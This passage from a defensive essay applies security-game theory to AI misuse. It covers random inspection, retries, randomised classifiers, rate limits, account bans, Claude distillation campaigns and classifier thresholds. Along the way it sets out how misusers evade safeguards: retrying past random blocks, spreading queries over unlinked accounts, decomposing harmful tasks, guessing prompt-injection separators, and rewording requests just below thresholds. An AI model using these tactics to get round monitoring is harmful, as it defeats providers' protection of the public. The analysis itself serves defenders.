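and averages the scores over the rounds so far. Squares with high scores become more attractive in the model's predictions. For kinds of square that players have not yet seen, SHARP borrows the scores of the five most similar ones. It gives past results only a quarter of their full weight after the first round, because one round shows how players respond to only a few levels of coverage.

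SHARP also changes how the model treats probabilities. When the team fitted ordinary SUQR to the first round, the weight on coverage came out positive, which implied that poachers preferred squares with more patrols. The best response to such poachers would be a fixed patrol that always left some squares open. In fact, the players avoided heavily guarded squares but paid little attention to differences between low and moderate coverage. SHARP therefore uses a curve that underweights low and moderate probabilities and overweights high ones. If people who misuse AI systems behave similarly, a small chance of inspection may deter them less than the standard game predicts.

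Even with this correction, the other models did badly at first. In the second round in one park, the rangers averaged −5.26 with the corrected SUQR, −0.18 with maximin and −0.10 with SHARP. SHARP did better than every other strategy throughout the experiment, but in that round maximin, which needs no data about attackers, improved on SUQR by nearly as much.

A provider that fits a model to its own logs could make the same mistake as the corrected SUQR. The logs show how misusers behaved under the monitoring in place at the time, which may be a poor guide to what they would do under a very different policy. *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (De Nittis and Trovò, 2018) describes a method that can learn an attacker's preferences from responses to just three defender strategies. The method assumes that the attacker does not adapt, but the poaching experiment suggests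 that people do.

### From volunteers to real misusers

An online worker who spends 42 seconds on a game worth a few cents has little reason to calculate. Players in the eight-gate games who saw the probabilities had enough information to find the best gate with a spreadsheet, so their mistakes reflect low effort as much as limited ability. A fraud group that depends on its choices for income would presumably try harder. But real misusers do not get a table of exact payoffs and probabilities. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their players and the way the game presented choices do not match real attacks, and they suggest adjusting the parameters over time.

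The closest to professionals are the intelligence experts in the study by Nguyen and colleagues, 27 current and former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit. Their *λ* was 0.91, compared with 0.77 for online workers in the same games. At these values, the experts would choose the better of two targets that differ by 2 points 86% of the time, and the workers 82%. The strategy for perfect choosers did worse than SUQR's in all 22 games against the experts, and significantly worse in 19. This is good evidence that professional experience does not make people perfect at this game. But the experts were making quick choices in a short experiment, and they might do much better with weeks to prepare and something of their own at stake.

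Reports on real misuse contain more evidence of attackers' persistence than of their skill at choosing targets. Anthropic (2025) described a romance-scam bot, a store for stolen payment cards and a service selling synthetic identities, and noted that criminals keep looking for ways around its safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including fraud, influence operations and biological misuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) adds that some cases involved state surveillance and that Anthropic banned the accounts in every case.

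These groups have very different resources. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three AI laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of Anthropic's models. An organisation on that scale can treat a banned account as a routine expense. At the other extreme, many people presumably try a prohibited request once, out of curiosity, and give up when the system refuses. They would rarely appear in a report about organised misuse, but they could make up a large share of the refusals a provider records.

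Misusers also differ in what they want. Someone who runs a romance scam may never consider a weapons request, however lightly the provider monitors it. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) describes a study of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity. About two thirds had used AI to make offensive tools such as malware. This shows what these users chose, but to estimate *λ*, a provider would also need to know which alternatives they considered and what each was worth to them.

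This matters because, under quantal response, any spread of attacks counts as a sign of imperfect choice. Suppose a provider using the original coverage of 0.6 and 0.4 sees the 41%, 41% and 18% from the example. All the misusers may have *λ* = 1, or they may belong to three groups, each interested in only one domain. If the provider moves to coverage of 0.8 and 0.2, the expected loss is about 4 under the first explanation. Under the second, nobody switches domain and the loss is about 10. The provider could tell the two explanations apart by changing coverage and watching whether the same misusers move, but not by studying attacks under one policy.

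For distinct groups like these, An and colleagues recommend a game with several types of attacker, like the one ARMOR uses. The provider would then have to estimate each group's payoffs and size.

### Automated attackers

Attackers can use software to avoid several human weaknesses, such as getting bored or clinging to a first guess. A program can try every domain, record what gets through and pick the one with the best results. Most of its remaining errors come from having too few observations.

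Those errors can look a lot like quantal response. In the earlier steering example, a *λ* of about 1.2 reproduces the misuser's 44% error rate after 30 probes in each domain, and a *λ* of about 7.6 reproduces the 18% rate after 1,000. An automated attacker's *λ* therefore depends heavily on how much probing the provider allows, and a provider that estimated *λ* from early attempts would underestimate how well the attacker would choose later.

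The case is less clear for an agent that uses a language model to choose its targets. Language models learn from human writing and may pick up human habits, such as choosing safe options too often. Their choices can also depend on how a prompt words the options or which one it lists first. Working faster does not correct these biases, and an agent that chooses consistently may repeat the same mistake.

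Quantal response superficially resembles how language models usually choose words, because both use a formula of the same form. In language models, a setting called temperature controls the randomness, and lowering it has the same effect as raising *λ*. But the scores in a language model's formula reflect how likely each word is to come next, not the attacker's payoff from each target. A lower temperature therefore makes a model more consistent, but not necessarily better at choosing targets.

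Quantal response treats attackers' mistakes as independent, so in a large population, attacks spread across the targets in predictable proportions. But if thousands of misusers rely on agents built on the same model, many could make the same mistake at once and concentrate their attacks in a domain the provider expected them to avoid.

A provider can run a language model through simulated versions of the game thousands of times and measure what it chooses, which an airport cannot do with a terrorist group. The results would not apply to attackers who use a different model, or to an agent that writes a short program to compare the domains instead of relying on its own judgement. Current models can easily write such a program, so it is probably safer to assume that automated attackers will come close to the best response once they have enough data.

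### Planning for a mixed population

A provider is likely to face careful planners, careless users and software at the same time. An average *λ* would describe this mix poorly. If careless users make most of the attempts, they will dominate the estimate, even if a few skilled groups do most of the damage.

The table shows the provider's expected loss in the three-domain example under four plans.

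| Coverage of weapons, malware, spam | Perfect chooser | *λ* = 1 | Random chooser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61, 0.39, 0 (narrow steering) | 3.1 | 15.9 | 14.4 |
| 0.80, 0.20, 0 (best for *λ* = 1) | 4.0 | 4.0 | 8.3 |
| 0.90, 0.10, 0 (MATCH with *β* = 1) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 5.2 |
| 0.95, 0.05, 0 (maximin) | 4.8 | 4.7 | 3.5 |

If half the misusers choose perfectly and half at random, the provider loses 8.7 on average with narrow steering and 4.1 with maximin. Maximin is the better plan unless nearly all the misusers choose almost perfectly, and even then the provider loses less than 2 more than with narrow steering. Unlike MATCH, maximin does not require the provider to know what misuse is worth to the misuser, which is the hardest number to estimate. MATCH's *β* also compares the two sides' payoffs, so a value of 1 has no special meaning when the provider's payoffs are measured on a different scale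 from the misuser's.

Inspecting every weapons request and nothing else would do nearly as well as maximin here, with a loss of at most 5 whatever the misuser chose. Both plans work well because the provider loses 20 times as much from an uncaught weapons request as from an uncaught malware request, so misusers who choose malware do relatively little harm. If the loss from uncaught malware were 80 instead of 5, inspecting only weapons requests could lose 80. Maximin would then set coverage at about 0.56 for weapons and 0.44 for malware and lose at most about 44, while the best plan against a perfect chooser would lose about 40.

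## Random checks when the attacker can try again

The standard game ends after one attack, so the defender only has to set the odds of a check for a single attempt. A person misusing an AI service can send thousands of queries, and odds that protect well against one query may give almost no protection against a hundred.

Randomising helps the defender in the standard game because the defender cannot protect every target, the attacker must choose a target before learning which ones are protected, and the attacker is penalised if caught.

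### The three conditions on an AI service

Lightweight classifiers check every query, but larger models and human reviewers can inspect only some of them. If some queries are chosen at random for this closer inspection, no query is certain to escape it.

The misuser must choose each query before the provider makes its random draw, but after a refusal can send another query and get a new draw. If the provider keeps the same draw for longer, the misuser may find out what it was. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, a 2023 paper, analyses a game in which people see which classifier the defender has drawn before they adapt to it, so the odds alone don't determine how they behave.

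The cost of being caught is where an AI service differs most from an airport, because a misuser who is caught can often try again. In the earlier example with three domains, suppose the misuser wants one successful request, keeps trying until one passes, and loses 2 each time the provider catches an attempt. With a fresh draw each time and coverage *c*,

expected payoff with retries = (expected payoff from one attempt) / (1 − *c*)

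With coverage of 0.6 for weapons and 0.4 for malware, a single attempt in either domain was worth 2.8 to the misuser. With retries, weapons requests are worth 7 and malware requests 4.67. The misuser therefore chooses weapons, and the provider loses 100 because a request will eventually get through. Coverage of about 0.71 for weapons and 0.29 for malware would make the two domains equally attractive again, but the misuser would still get 5.17. Without a sanction, the misuser would get the full 10 from weapons at any coverage below 1. If the first catch permanently ended the misuser's access, the payoff with the original coverage would return to 2.8.

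### Blocking and detecting

An attacker who keeps trying is more likely to get a query past random blocking, but also more likely to be caught by random detection. Suppose a provider blocks each harmful query with an independent probability of 0.9. Separately, suppose it samples 2% of queries for review, and reviewers recognise every harmful query they see.

| Harmful queries sent | Chance that at least one passes the block | Chance that the review notices at least one |
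|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% |
| 10 | 65% | 18% |
| 22 | 90% | 36% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 87% |

Against a single query, the block looks far stronger than the review. By the hundredth query, the block has almost certainly failed at least once, while the review has probably found something.

Real attempts can come close to being independent. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tested a small open-weight model with and without a guardrail written into its instructions. The most effective kind of attack succeeded in 50% of single attempts without the guardrail and 46% with it. After ten attempts, the estimated success rates were 99.6% and 99.4%. Resending one prompt ten times was less effective, at 93.6% without the guardrail, because some prompts hardly ever succeed. Since the guardrail made no detectable difference even to single attempts, the test cannot show how quickly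 an effective guardrail's protection would shrink over repeated attempts.

The 87% chance of detection falls to 63% if reviewers recognise only half of the harmful queries they see. If the misuser spreads the 100 queries over 100 accounts, the review is just as likely to find one, but a ban removes only the account that sent it unless the provider can link the others to the same person. At a billion queries a day, reviewing 2% means reviewing 20 million, so a larger model would have to do most of the work, with people seeing only what it flags.

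A misuser who has to try many times before getting an answer accumulates refusals, even if that one answer is enough to do the harm. *LaCache* (2026), a paper on systems that reuse stored answers, applies the same formula to repeated attacks and notes that the extra attempts make an attacker much easier to detect through ordinary monitoring. A provider that blocks queries without recording them loses this advantage.

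### Fresh draws and lasting draws

The figures for blocking are based on a fresh random draw for every query. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) compares this with a draw that stays fixed. If a classifier with fresh draws labels an input correctly with probability *p*, it labels that input correctly *N* times in a row with probability *p*ᴺ. A classifier that reuses the same random numbers always gives the same answer to the same input, so an attacker gains nothing by resending it.

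They tested this on a defence that adds random noise to several copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. Accuracy fell as the attacker repeated the attempt against fresh noise, but stayed level when the noise was the same each time. Fixing the noise can weaken a defence, though, if the attacker is able to tailor inputs to it. In another test, a defence that cleans up images before classifying them withstood such attacks on 88% of images with fresh noise and 67% with fixed noise. Alternating between two noise patterns raised this to 83%, so most of the protection did not depend on drawing new noise every time.

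A provider could make one random draw for each account or type of request and keep the result. Suppose it applies a strict filter to a random 90% of accounts. A misuser with one account can then retry without improving the odds. Each new account gets its own draw, though, and with 22 accounts the misuser has a 90% chance that at least one escapes the filter. A draw for each type of request would apply to all of the misuser's accounts, but the provider would have to recognise reworded requests as the same type. Any type that escaped the filter would also stay open to everyone until the next draw. If the provider redrew every week, a patient misuser would have the same 90% chance after 22 weeks.

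For detection, it is usually better to make a new random draw for each query. Suppose a provider can read 2% of queries, and a misuser sends 100 harmful ones from one account. The provider has an 87% chance of noticing the misuser if it draws each query separately, but only a 2% chance if it reads everything from 2% of accounts. Both methods find the same number of harmful queries on average, but the second finds many in each of a few accounts, when one per account would have been enough for a ban.

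### When the harm takes many answers

Some harms require a long series of successful queries. A fraud group may need hundreds of convincing messages, for example, and a difficult technical project may need help at many stages. In these cases, a small chance of detection on each query can add up to a large chance over the whole series.

The table shows the chance that a misuser finishes such a project unnoticed if the provider reviews 2% of attempts and the project ends the first time a review detects misuse. In the last column, the provider also blocks each attempt with probability 0.9, independently of earlier attempts, and the misuser retries until they have every answer.

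| Answers needed | Review only | Review and random blocking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 83% |
| 20 | 67% | 2% |
| 100 | 13% | Almost 0% |

Blocking helps here even though the misuser eventually gets past it. The misuser has to make about ten attempts for each answer, and the provider may review any of them.

Arms control researchers studied a similar problem long before language models. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) models an inspector who has fewer inspections than time periods and a violator who may need several successful violations, for example to steal enough nuclear material for a bomb. Getting caught ends the game. If there are two inspections over 20 periods, no penalty beyond being stopped, and no reward until the last violation, a violator who needs one success has a 90% chance of achieving it in this model. The chance falls to 55% for five successes and 24% for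 ten.

In this model, the inspector's best probability of inspecting does not depend on how many violations have already succeeded. This would help a provider, which doesn't know how many it has missed. The result requires the penalty for each violation to be proportional to what the violator would have gained from it. Von Stengel also shows that an inspector who can commit to the inspection schedule does better, because the violator then acts legally while any inspections remain. On an AI service, however, a misuser who is caught may lose only one account, and never sees the provider run out of inspections.

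Averages over many answers can also hide a sudden change. Once a misuser finds a method that works for nearly any request, the second answer may take far less effort than the first. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, therefore propose measuring how many harmful requests testers can get fulfilled as they spend more time evading the safeguards. The provider adds time for every ban the testers would have received, then compares the total effort with what a novice would be willing to spend. In their hypothetical example, the provider also updates its safeguards every 24 hours against newly discovered methods, so that none works for long. Measuring fulfilled requests over time is better than measuring the success rate of a single attempt when the harm takes many answers, but if one answer is enough, the time to the first success matters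 most.

A harder case arises when harmless users also want each of the answers. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies such tasks, assuming that the provider cannot connect all of a misuser's accounts. If the misuser gets one attempt at each answer, the provider's best policy is to make a single random draw for the whole campaign to decide whether to block. If it blocks, it refuses one necessary answer for every task, which stops them all. On the paper's collection of 91 tasks, an ideal defender could stop a quarter of the tasks by refusing 2.2% of harmless requests for the same kinds of answer, or all of the tasks by refusing 17.5%.

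Retries make this worse. A block that lasts through retries can still work, but harmless users who retry are also refused each time, so a provider with a fixed cap on the share of harmless requests it refuses can block fewer tasks. Sun and colleagues prove that the misuser's chance of success approaches certainty as retries increase. They tested ten policies, allowing refusals of at most 1% of harmless requests for the answers the misuser wanted and 0.5% of other traffic. Every policy either exceeded those limits or failed to stop the attacks. They conclude that judging queries better is not enough and that the provider needs another measure, such as linking accounts or making new ones harder or more expensive to open.

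### Randomised classifiers

A defender can also inspect every query and randomise which classifier to use. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, analysed a defender who draws one of two classifiers for each input. An attack tailored to one classifier always gets past it, and also gets past the other unless the two disagree about that input. Against such attacks, the defender's best policy is to use each classifier half the time, even if one is more accurate. If the two disagree on 10% of inputs, the attack still succeeds 95% of the time. More accurate classifiers agree more often, so randomisation helps less as both improve. Against indiscriminate attacks, such as much spam, the defender should usually use only the more accurate classifier.

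A related proposal is to randomise the threshold. *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification* starts from the problem that attackers can stay just below a fixed threshold. But if the threshold is redrawn for every query, a misuser could resend a blocked query until the threshold is high enough to let it through.

Two later theorems seem to conflict, but they describe different games. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020), Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues proved that for any deterministic classifier, some random mixture performs better when the attacker incurs a penalty for altering inputs. Their own mixture classified 55% of attacked images correctly on a standard test, compared with 42% for a leading deterministic defence. But according to *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023),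 Dbouk and Shanbhag later broke that defence by large margins. In *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (2023), Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues proved that for a two-way decision, such as whether to block a query, any randomised classifier has a deterministic counterpart that performs at least as well. In their game, the attacker can alter inputs within a limit without penalty.

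Both theorems concern the average error when the attacker gets one random draw of the classifier. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues point out that Lucas and colleagues asked a different question, about repeated attempts. Even the result that favours randomising therefore gives a provider little reason to redraw its classifier for every query.

Recent work on safeguards has run into the same problem. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) proposes a defence that misleads attackers who use a classifier's scores to refine their inputs. The paper rejects a randomised version because an attacker could repeat a query until two different outputs appeared, which would take only about five times as many queries. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that allowing an attacker one safeguard decision instead of many slowed the loss of protection about fourfold but did not stop it, because the model's own answers also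 vary. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025) suggests changing safeguards over time so what an attacker learns goes out of date.

Randomness holds up much better against repeated attempts when the attacker has to guess a secret, as with a password. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) describes a defence that randomly chooses a separator for each request from a list of *n*, so each guess has a 1/*n* chance of being right. With 100 separators, an attacker who makes 230 guesses has a 90% chance of guessing correctly at least once. With a million separators, 1,000 guesses give a chance of about 0.1%. Lengthening the list costs little, whereas each extra inspection costs money. But attackers sometimes succeeded even when they guessed wrong, and a longer list doesn't reduce that risk.

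### A Stackelberg game over many turns

In *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, Han and Zhu (2025) model a whole conversation as one game. In each round, the defender answers, refuses or redirects the attacker towards something safer, and the attacker sees that response before writing the next prompt. If the conversation ends in a harmful answer, the attacker gets 1 and the defender gets −1. Otherwise, both get 0.

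In principle, the defender can solve the game backwards, finding the best choice in the final round and then in each earlier one. This can show when a response that looks safe now would make a later attack easier. Real conversations have far too many possible prompts for this, so Han and Zhu explore a sample of them with a search method from robot motion planning. Their defender simulates how an attacker might continue, records which prompts led to harmful answers, and blocks new prompts that closely resemble them.

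The table shows how many harmful answers an attacker obtained in tests of the defence on DeepSeek-V3, averaged over five runs. The attacker concentrated on the most promising lines of search.

| Rounds | No defence | With the defence | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17.0 | 5.0 | 71% |
| 100 | 46.4 | 17.7 | 62% |
| 200 | 79.0 | 39.4 | 50% |

The defence helped at every attack length, but it helped less as the attacker got more rounds. Against a less focused search, the reduction in successes stayed at around three quarters. The defence worked less well on some other models. On Llama 3.1, it reduced the focused attacker's successes in 100 rounds from 33.8 to only 27.2.

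The experiment shows that looking ahead can help a defender against someone who learns from each reply. It does not test random inspection, because the defender never randomises and has no scarce resource to allocate. The payoffs also leave out harmless users, so the defender would lose nothing by refusing every prompt. Han and Zhu argue that their defence is well targeted because it blocked few prompts, but they did not measure how many harmless prompts it would refuse.

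## Rate limits and the cost of accounts

A rate limit is the obvious way to give an attacker fewer rounds. It doesn't protect any particular target, because it treats a weapons request the same as a request for a recipe. A provider can cap every account at once, so it has nothing to allocate. How much the cap hampers a misuser depends on what another account costs.

### What each query costs a misuser

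Suppose the provider detects each prohibited query with probability *d* and bans the account the first time. An account then lasts 1/*d* queries on average, so

cost per query = *d* × (price of an account)

Say *d* is 0.2% and an account costs $20, including any false details needed to open it. The account lasts 500 queries on average, so each query costs 4 cents. Sending 16 million queries would take about 32,000 accounts and cost $640,000. These prices are invented, and they leave out what the provider charges for usage.

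Doubling either the price of an account or the probability of detection doubles the misuser's cost. Either change also affects honest customers, and heavy users are the most likely to be banned by mistake. If the provider wrongly bans an account once in every million harmless queries, a business that sends a million queries has a 63% chance of losing its account.

The rate limit does not appear in this formula, because it matters only to a misuser with a deadline. If each account can send *R* queries a day and the misuser has *T* days,

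accounts needed = (number of queries) × (*d* + 1/(*R* × *T*))

The first term covers accounts lost to bans, and the second covers accounts the misuser has to run at the same time. With a cap of 100 queries a day and a deadline of 30 days, the misuser needs about 5,300 accounts running at once, on top of the 32,000 replacements. The cap therefore adds only about a sixth to the cost. Halving the cap would require another 5,300 accounts, or another month if the misuser can wait.

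But the cap forces the misuser to run thousands of accounts at once, since a single account would take more than 400 years. This gives the provider a chance to notice that the accounts are linked.

### When one detection exposes a group

A misuser's accounts may share a payment card or a network address, or send queries on the same schedule. Suppose the misuser runs accounts in groups of 100, and the provider finds all the others in a group once it detects one. The group sends 500 queries on average before the first detection, or five per account, and then the misuser loses all 100 accounts. Each query costs $4 instead of 4 cents, and 16 million queries would cost $64 million. If the provider finds each of the other accounts only half the time, a query still costs about $2.

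The misuser can respond by keeping the accounts from being linked. If that takes an extra $5 per account and works perfectly, the cost per query is only 5 cents. Linking therefore raises the misuser's costs by no more than the cost of evading it, which may be far less than the hundredfold increase suggests. Linking also makes mistakes more serious. Students at one university may share a network address, and a single false detection could cause all of them to lose their accounts.

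### The campaigns to copy Claude

The best evidence on account replacement comes from attempts to copy AI models by distillation, or training one model on another's answers. In February 2026, Anthropic attributed the 24,000 false accounts mentioned earlier to three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and accused them of using the accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Even if every account had ended in a separate ban, there would have been only one ban for about every 670 exchanges, so *d* would have been at most 0.15%.

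Use per account varied widely around the average. Moonshot made 3.4 million exchanges through hundreds of accounts, an average of at least 3,400 per account. Because it used several kinds of account, Anthropic found the activity harder to recognise as one operation. DeepSeek's accounts were easier to link because they shared payment methods and sent similar traffic at coordinated times.

Companies that resell access to AI models supplied many of the accounts. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 false accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. MiniMax, one of the copiers, redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, so a provider that waits a few weeks to set limits on a new model may be too late.

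The campaigns grew during 2026. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, a Reuters report, describes a letter in which Anthropic accused Alibaba of conducting 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in about six weeks. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) gives figures for several other campaigns. The last column of the table shows exchanges per account per day.

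| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | 26 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million a day | Over 3,500 | About 850 |
| Zhipu, ten days in June | 770,609 | 273 | 280 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 13 |
| Moonshot, ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 6 |

A cap of 100 exchanges a day would have forced Alibaba to use about 30,000 accounts at its peak, but would hardly have affected Xiaomi or Moonshot if they spread their traffic evenly. The averages per account understate how busy accounts were while active, since the traffic of an account that lasted three days is averaged over the whole period. Even so, a uniform cap low enough to catch Moonshot's accounts would also stop ordinary customers.

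Banning linked accounts in bulk did not stop Alibaba either. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. At the invented price of $20 per account, replacing the first pool would cost about $100,000. Anthropic attributes over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July. If that count is comparable with the letter's, at least 122 million came after 5 June, and the daily average more than tripled. The higher count may also include earlier traffic that Anthropic had missed.

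Copiers can pay much less than honest customers, because some resellers use stolen cards and login details. Experiments are cheap too. One company sent over 12,000 requests to test methods of extracting Claude's reasoning, then used the methods that worked in a larger campaign. At 4 cents a request, the test would have cost about $480.

Some copiers didn't need accounts of their own. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and MiniMax set up a reselling service through a shell company. The people asking the questions may be ordinary users, so limits on each user's volume would do little to stop the copying.

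### What the accused and others replied

According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. US officials have backed the companies' accusations. In April, the White House accused foreign groups of copying on an industrial scale, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026).

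China's Commerce Ministry rejected the claims in July, in a statement that CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The ministry said that the claims had no evidence or legal basis, and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, for the state-run Global Times, that the ministry called the September accusations groundless and threatened countermeasures. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters about the letter. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that some independent researchers also saw no evidence that Moonshot had copied American models to build Kimi K3.

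AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) presents a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, including papers in which researchers openly describe training on American models' answers. This practice, called distillation, is legal and also common outside China, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models. In talks in July, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitment.

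The review is good evidence that the practice is widespread, but it does not confirm the false accounts or the volumes, which outsiders cannot check without Anthropic's records. The ministry's July statement does not mention false accounts. For rate limits, whether Anthropic grouped the accounts correctly matters more than which company was behind the traffic, since a grouping mistake would change every average in the table.

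### Limits that depend on the user

A provider can set different caps for different accounts. Suppose it allows new accounts only 20 queries a day for their first month. The misuser would then need nearly 27,000 accounts at once, instead of 5,300, to send 16 million queries in 30 days. A new customer who only chats might not notice the cap, but one who connects a coding agent probably would.

The misuser could open accounts early and leave them idle until the cap rises. The provider could raise the cap only after a record of normal use, but a reseller's account can build up such a record from its ordinary customers. Anthropic uses account age differently. It prevents new accounts on its programming interface from editing certain earlier parts of a conversation, which is a common step in extracting Claude's reasoning. The US agencies advise providers to watch for new accounts that immediately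 use their full allowance, and for subscriptions with far more use than one person would need.

They also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers. Unlike a ban, this gives a misuser no reason to replace the account unless they notice that the answers are worse. But an honest customer under suspicion would unknowingly pay for worse answers, and the agencies report that copiers already check the quality of their answers.

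Caps can also depend on the subject of the request. If its classifier can recognise virology, a provider might allow an unverified account only a few detailed virology questions a day and leave the limits on other subjects unchanged. This would do little against copying, since the copiers mostly wanted coding, reasoning and the use of software tools, which many honest customers also pay for.

Rate limits that vary by domain make some targets harder to attack than others, somewhat like coverage in a security game. But a reviewer who reads virology conversations has less time for other conversations, while a tighter limit on virology doesn't reduce the monitoring of malware. To set that limit, the provider has to decide how much inconvenience honest virologists should accept, and the mathematics of dividing scarce guards doesn't help with that.

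### Identity checks and vetted access

Checking identities raises the price of an account and makes a ban harder to escape. If the need for a convincing false identity raises the price from $20 to $200, each query in the earlier example costs 40 cents, and 16 million queries cost $6.4 million. In 2025, OpenAI began asking organisations for a government-issued ID before they could use some of its advanced models through its programming interface. Each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, which is in effect a rate limit on accounts.

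A verified account with a high cap is also worth stealing. Anthropic reports that resellers often use stolen credentials belonging to legitimate companies, in which case the person using the account is not the customer whose identity was checked. The provider still needs to watch for sudden changes in a verified customer's behavior.

Anthropic can require users to verify their identity when it sees signs of abuse, such as unauthorised reselling or use from a country it does not serve, and it bans those who fail. Most honest users therefore never face a check. In the earlier example, a service with ten million accounts flagged 900 of its 1,000 misusers and about 5,000 innocent people. If one honest person in five refused to show an ID or lacked a suitable one, checking only flagged accounts would shut out about 1,000 honest people, compared with two million if everyone were checked. But checking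 only flagged accounts would miss the 100 misusers who weren't flagged.

People also ask chatbots about illness, debt and legal trouble, and may stop if their names are attached to the conversations. A leak or a court order could reveal who asked what. The provider can reduce this risk by having a separate company check users' identity documents and return only a code that stays the same for each person. The provider could then enforce bans without keeping the documents itself, although someone would still have to keep a record linking each code to a name.

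With vetted access, a provider goes further and decides in advance who may use a sensitive capability. Anthropic has kept its Mythos Preview model from the general public and shares it with selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing software flaws. It later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. As of September, Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or its successor, Mythos 5.

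That is encouraging, but copiers could still learn a lot from the public models. Anthropic also can report only the attempts it notices. In its June letter, it argued that distillation would help China reach Mythos Preview's level. If so, restricting a model may delay the copying of its abilities but not prevent it.

Vetting also favours large institutions, which have official addresses and staff to complete the forms. An independent security researcher or a student may have an equally good reason for access but find it much harder to prove. Anthropic has tightened checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and startups because people opening false accounts most often exploited these routes, and honest applicants in those groups now face the stricter checks too.

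### How many queries the harm takes

Limits on volume work best against misuse that needs many queries and earns little from each. Copying a model can fit this description, though the scale varies. Lawfare notes that Google described an attack using 100,000 queries, which at 4 cents each would cost only $4,000. Fraud is often a better fit. Anthropic found a romance-scam operator using Claude to sustain conversations across thousands of invented personas, through many throwaway organisations. If each message cost 4 cents, a scam that earned an average of 3 cents per message would be unprofitable, but a copier who valued each answer at 10 cents would still have reason to continue.

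Some harms take very few queries. If each query has a 0.2% chance of being detected, a misuser who needs 100 answers has an 82% chance of getting them all from one $20 account. A cap of 20 queries a day would delay that misuser by less than a week, and would not delay someone who needs only one answer.

If the provider inspected such requests much more closely and detected 5% of them, the chance of finishing 100 queries on one account would fall to 0.6%. But a misuser who can replace each banned account would need only about six accounts on average, at a total cost of $120. Higher detection makes a large difference here only if the misuser cannot easily open a new account under another name.

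## Setting classifier thresholds against people who adapt

A provider can catch more misuse by lowering its classifier's threshold, but this also produces more false flags and gives reviewers more to read. Misusers respond to the threshold too. Some reword their requests until they score below it, some switch to a domain with a more lenient threshold, and others go to another provider. Even an unpublished threshold is a kind of commitment, because it stays in place long enough for misusers to learn roughly where it is. Kim and colleagues make a similar point about training-data filters, arguing that treating detection as a static problem encourages attackers to craft inputs that score just below the threshold.

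Harmful queries are so rare that even a good classifier mostly flags harmless ones. Suppose that 100 of a service's ten million daily queries are harmful, and its classifier has 95% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It flags 95 harmful queries and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct. Halving the false-positive rate raises that share to just under 2%. To make half of its flags correct, the classifier would have to wrongly flag only about one in 105,000 harmless queries.

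Counting flags by account helps separate misusers from harmless customers. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a harmless customer who sends 1,000 queries a month gets one false flag on average. If the errors were independent, only about 0.4% of such customers would get five or more, whereas someone who sent ten harmful queries almost certainly would. But a toxicologist doing legitimate work may set off the classifier every day, and a misuser can spread queries over several accounts. OpenAI describes using such thresholds in the system card for GPT-5.5, a document on the model's tests and safeguards. Accounts that reach them may get a closer automated review and sometimes a human one.

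### The best threshold before and after misusers respond

Suppose the provider can choose among three thresholds. In the table, flagging a harmless query counts as a loss of 1 and missing a harmful one as a loss of 400. All the numbers are invented.

| Threshold | False flags | Recall today | Cost today | Recall after rewording | Cost after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10,000 | 95% | 12,000 | 85% | 16,000 |
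| Medium | 2,000 | 80% | 10,000 | 50% | 22,000 |
| High | 500 | 60% | 16,500 | 20% | 32,500 |

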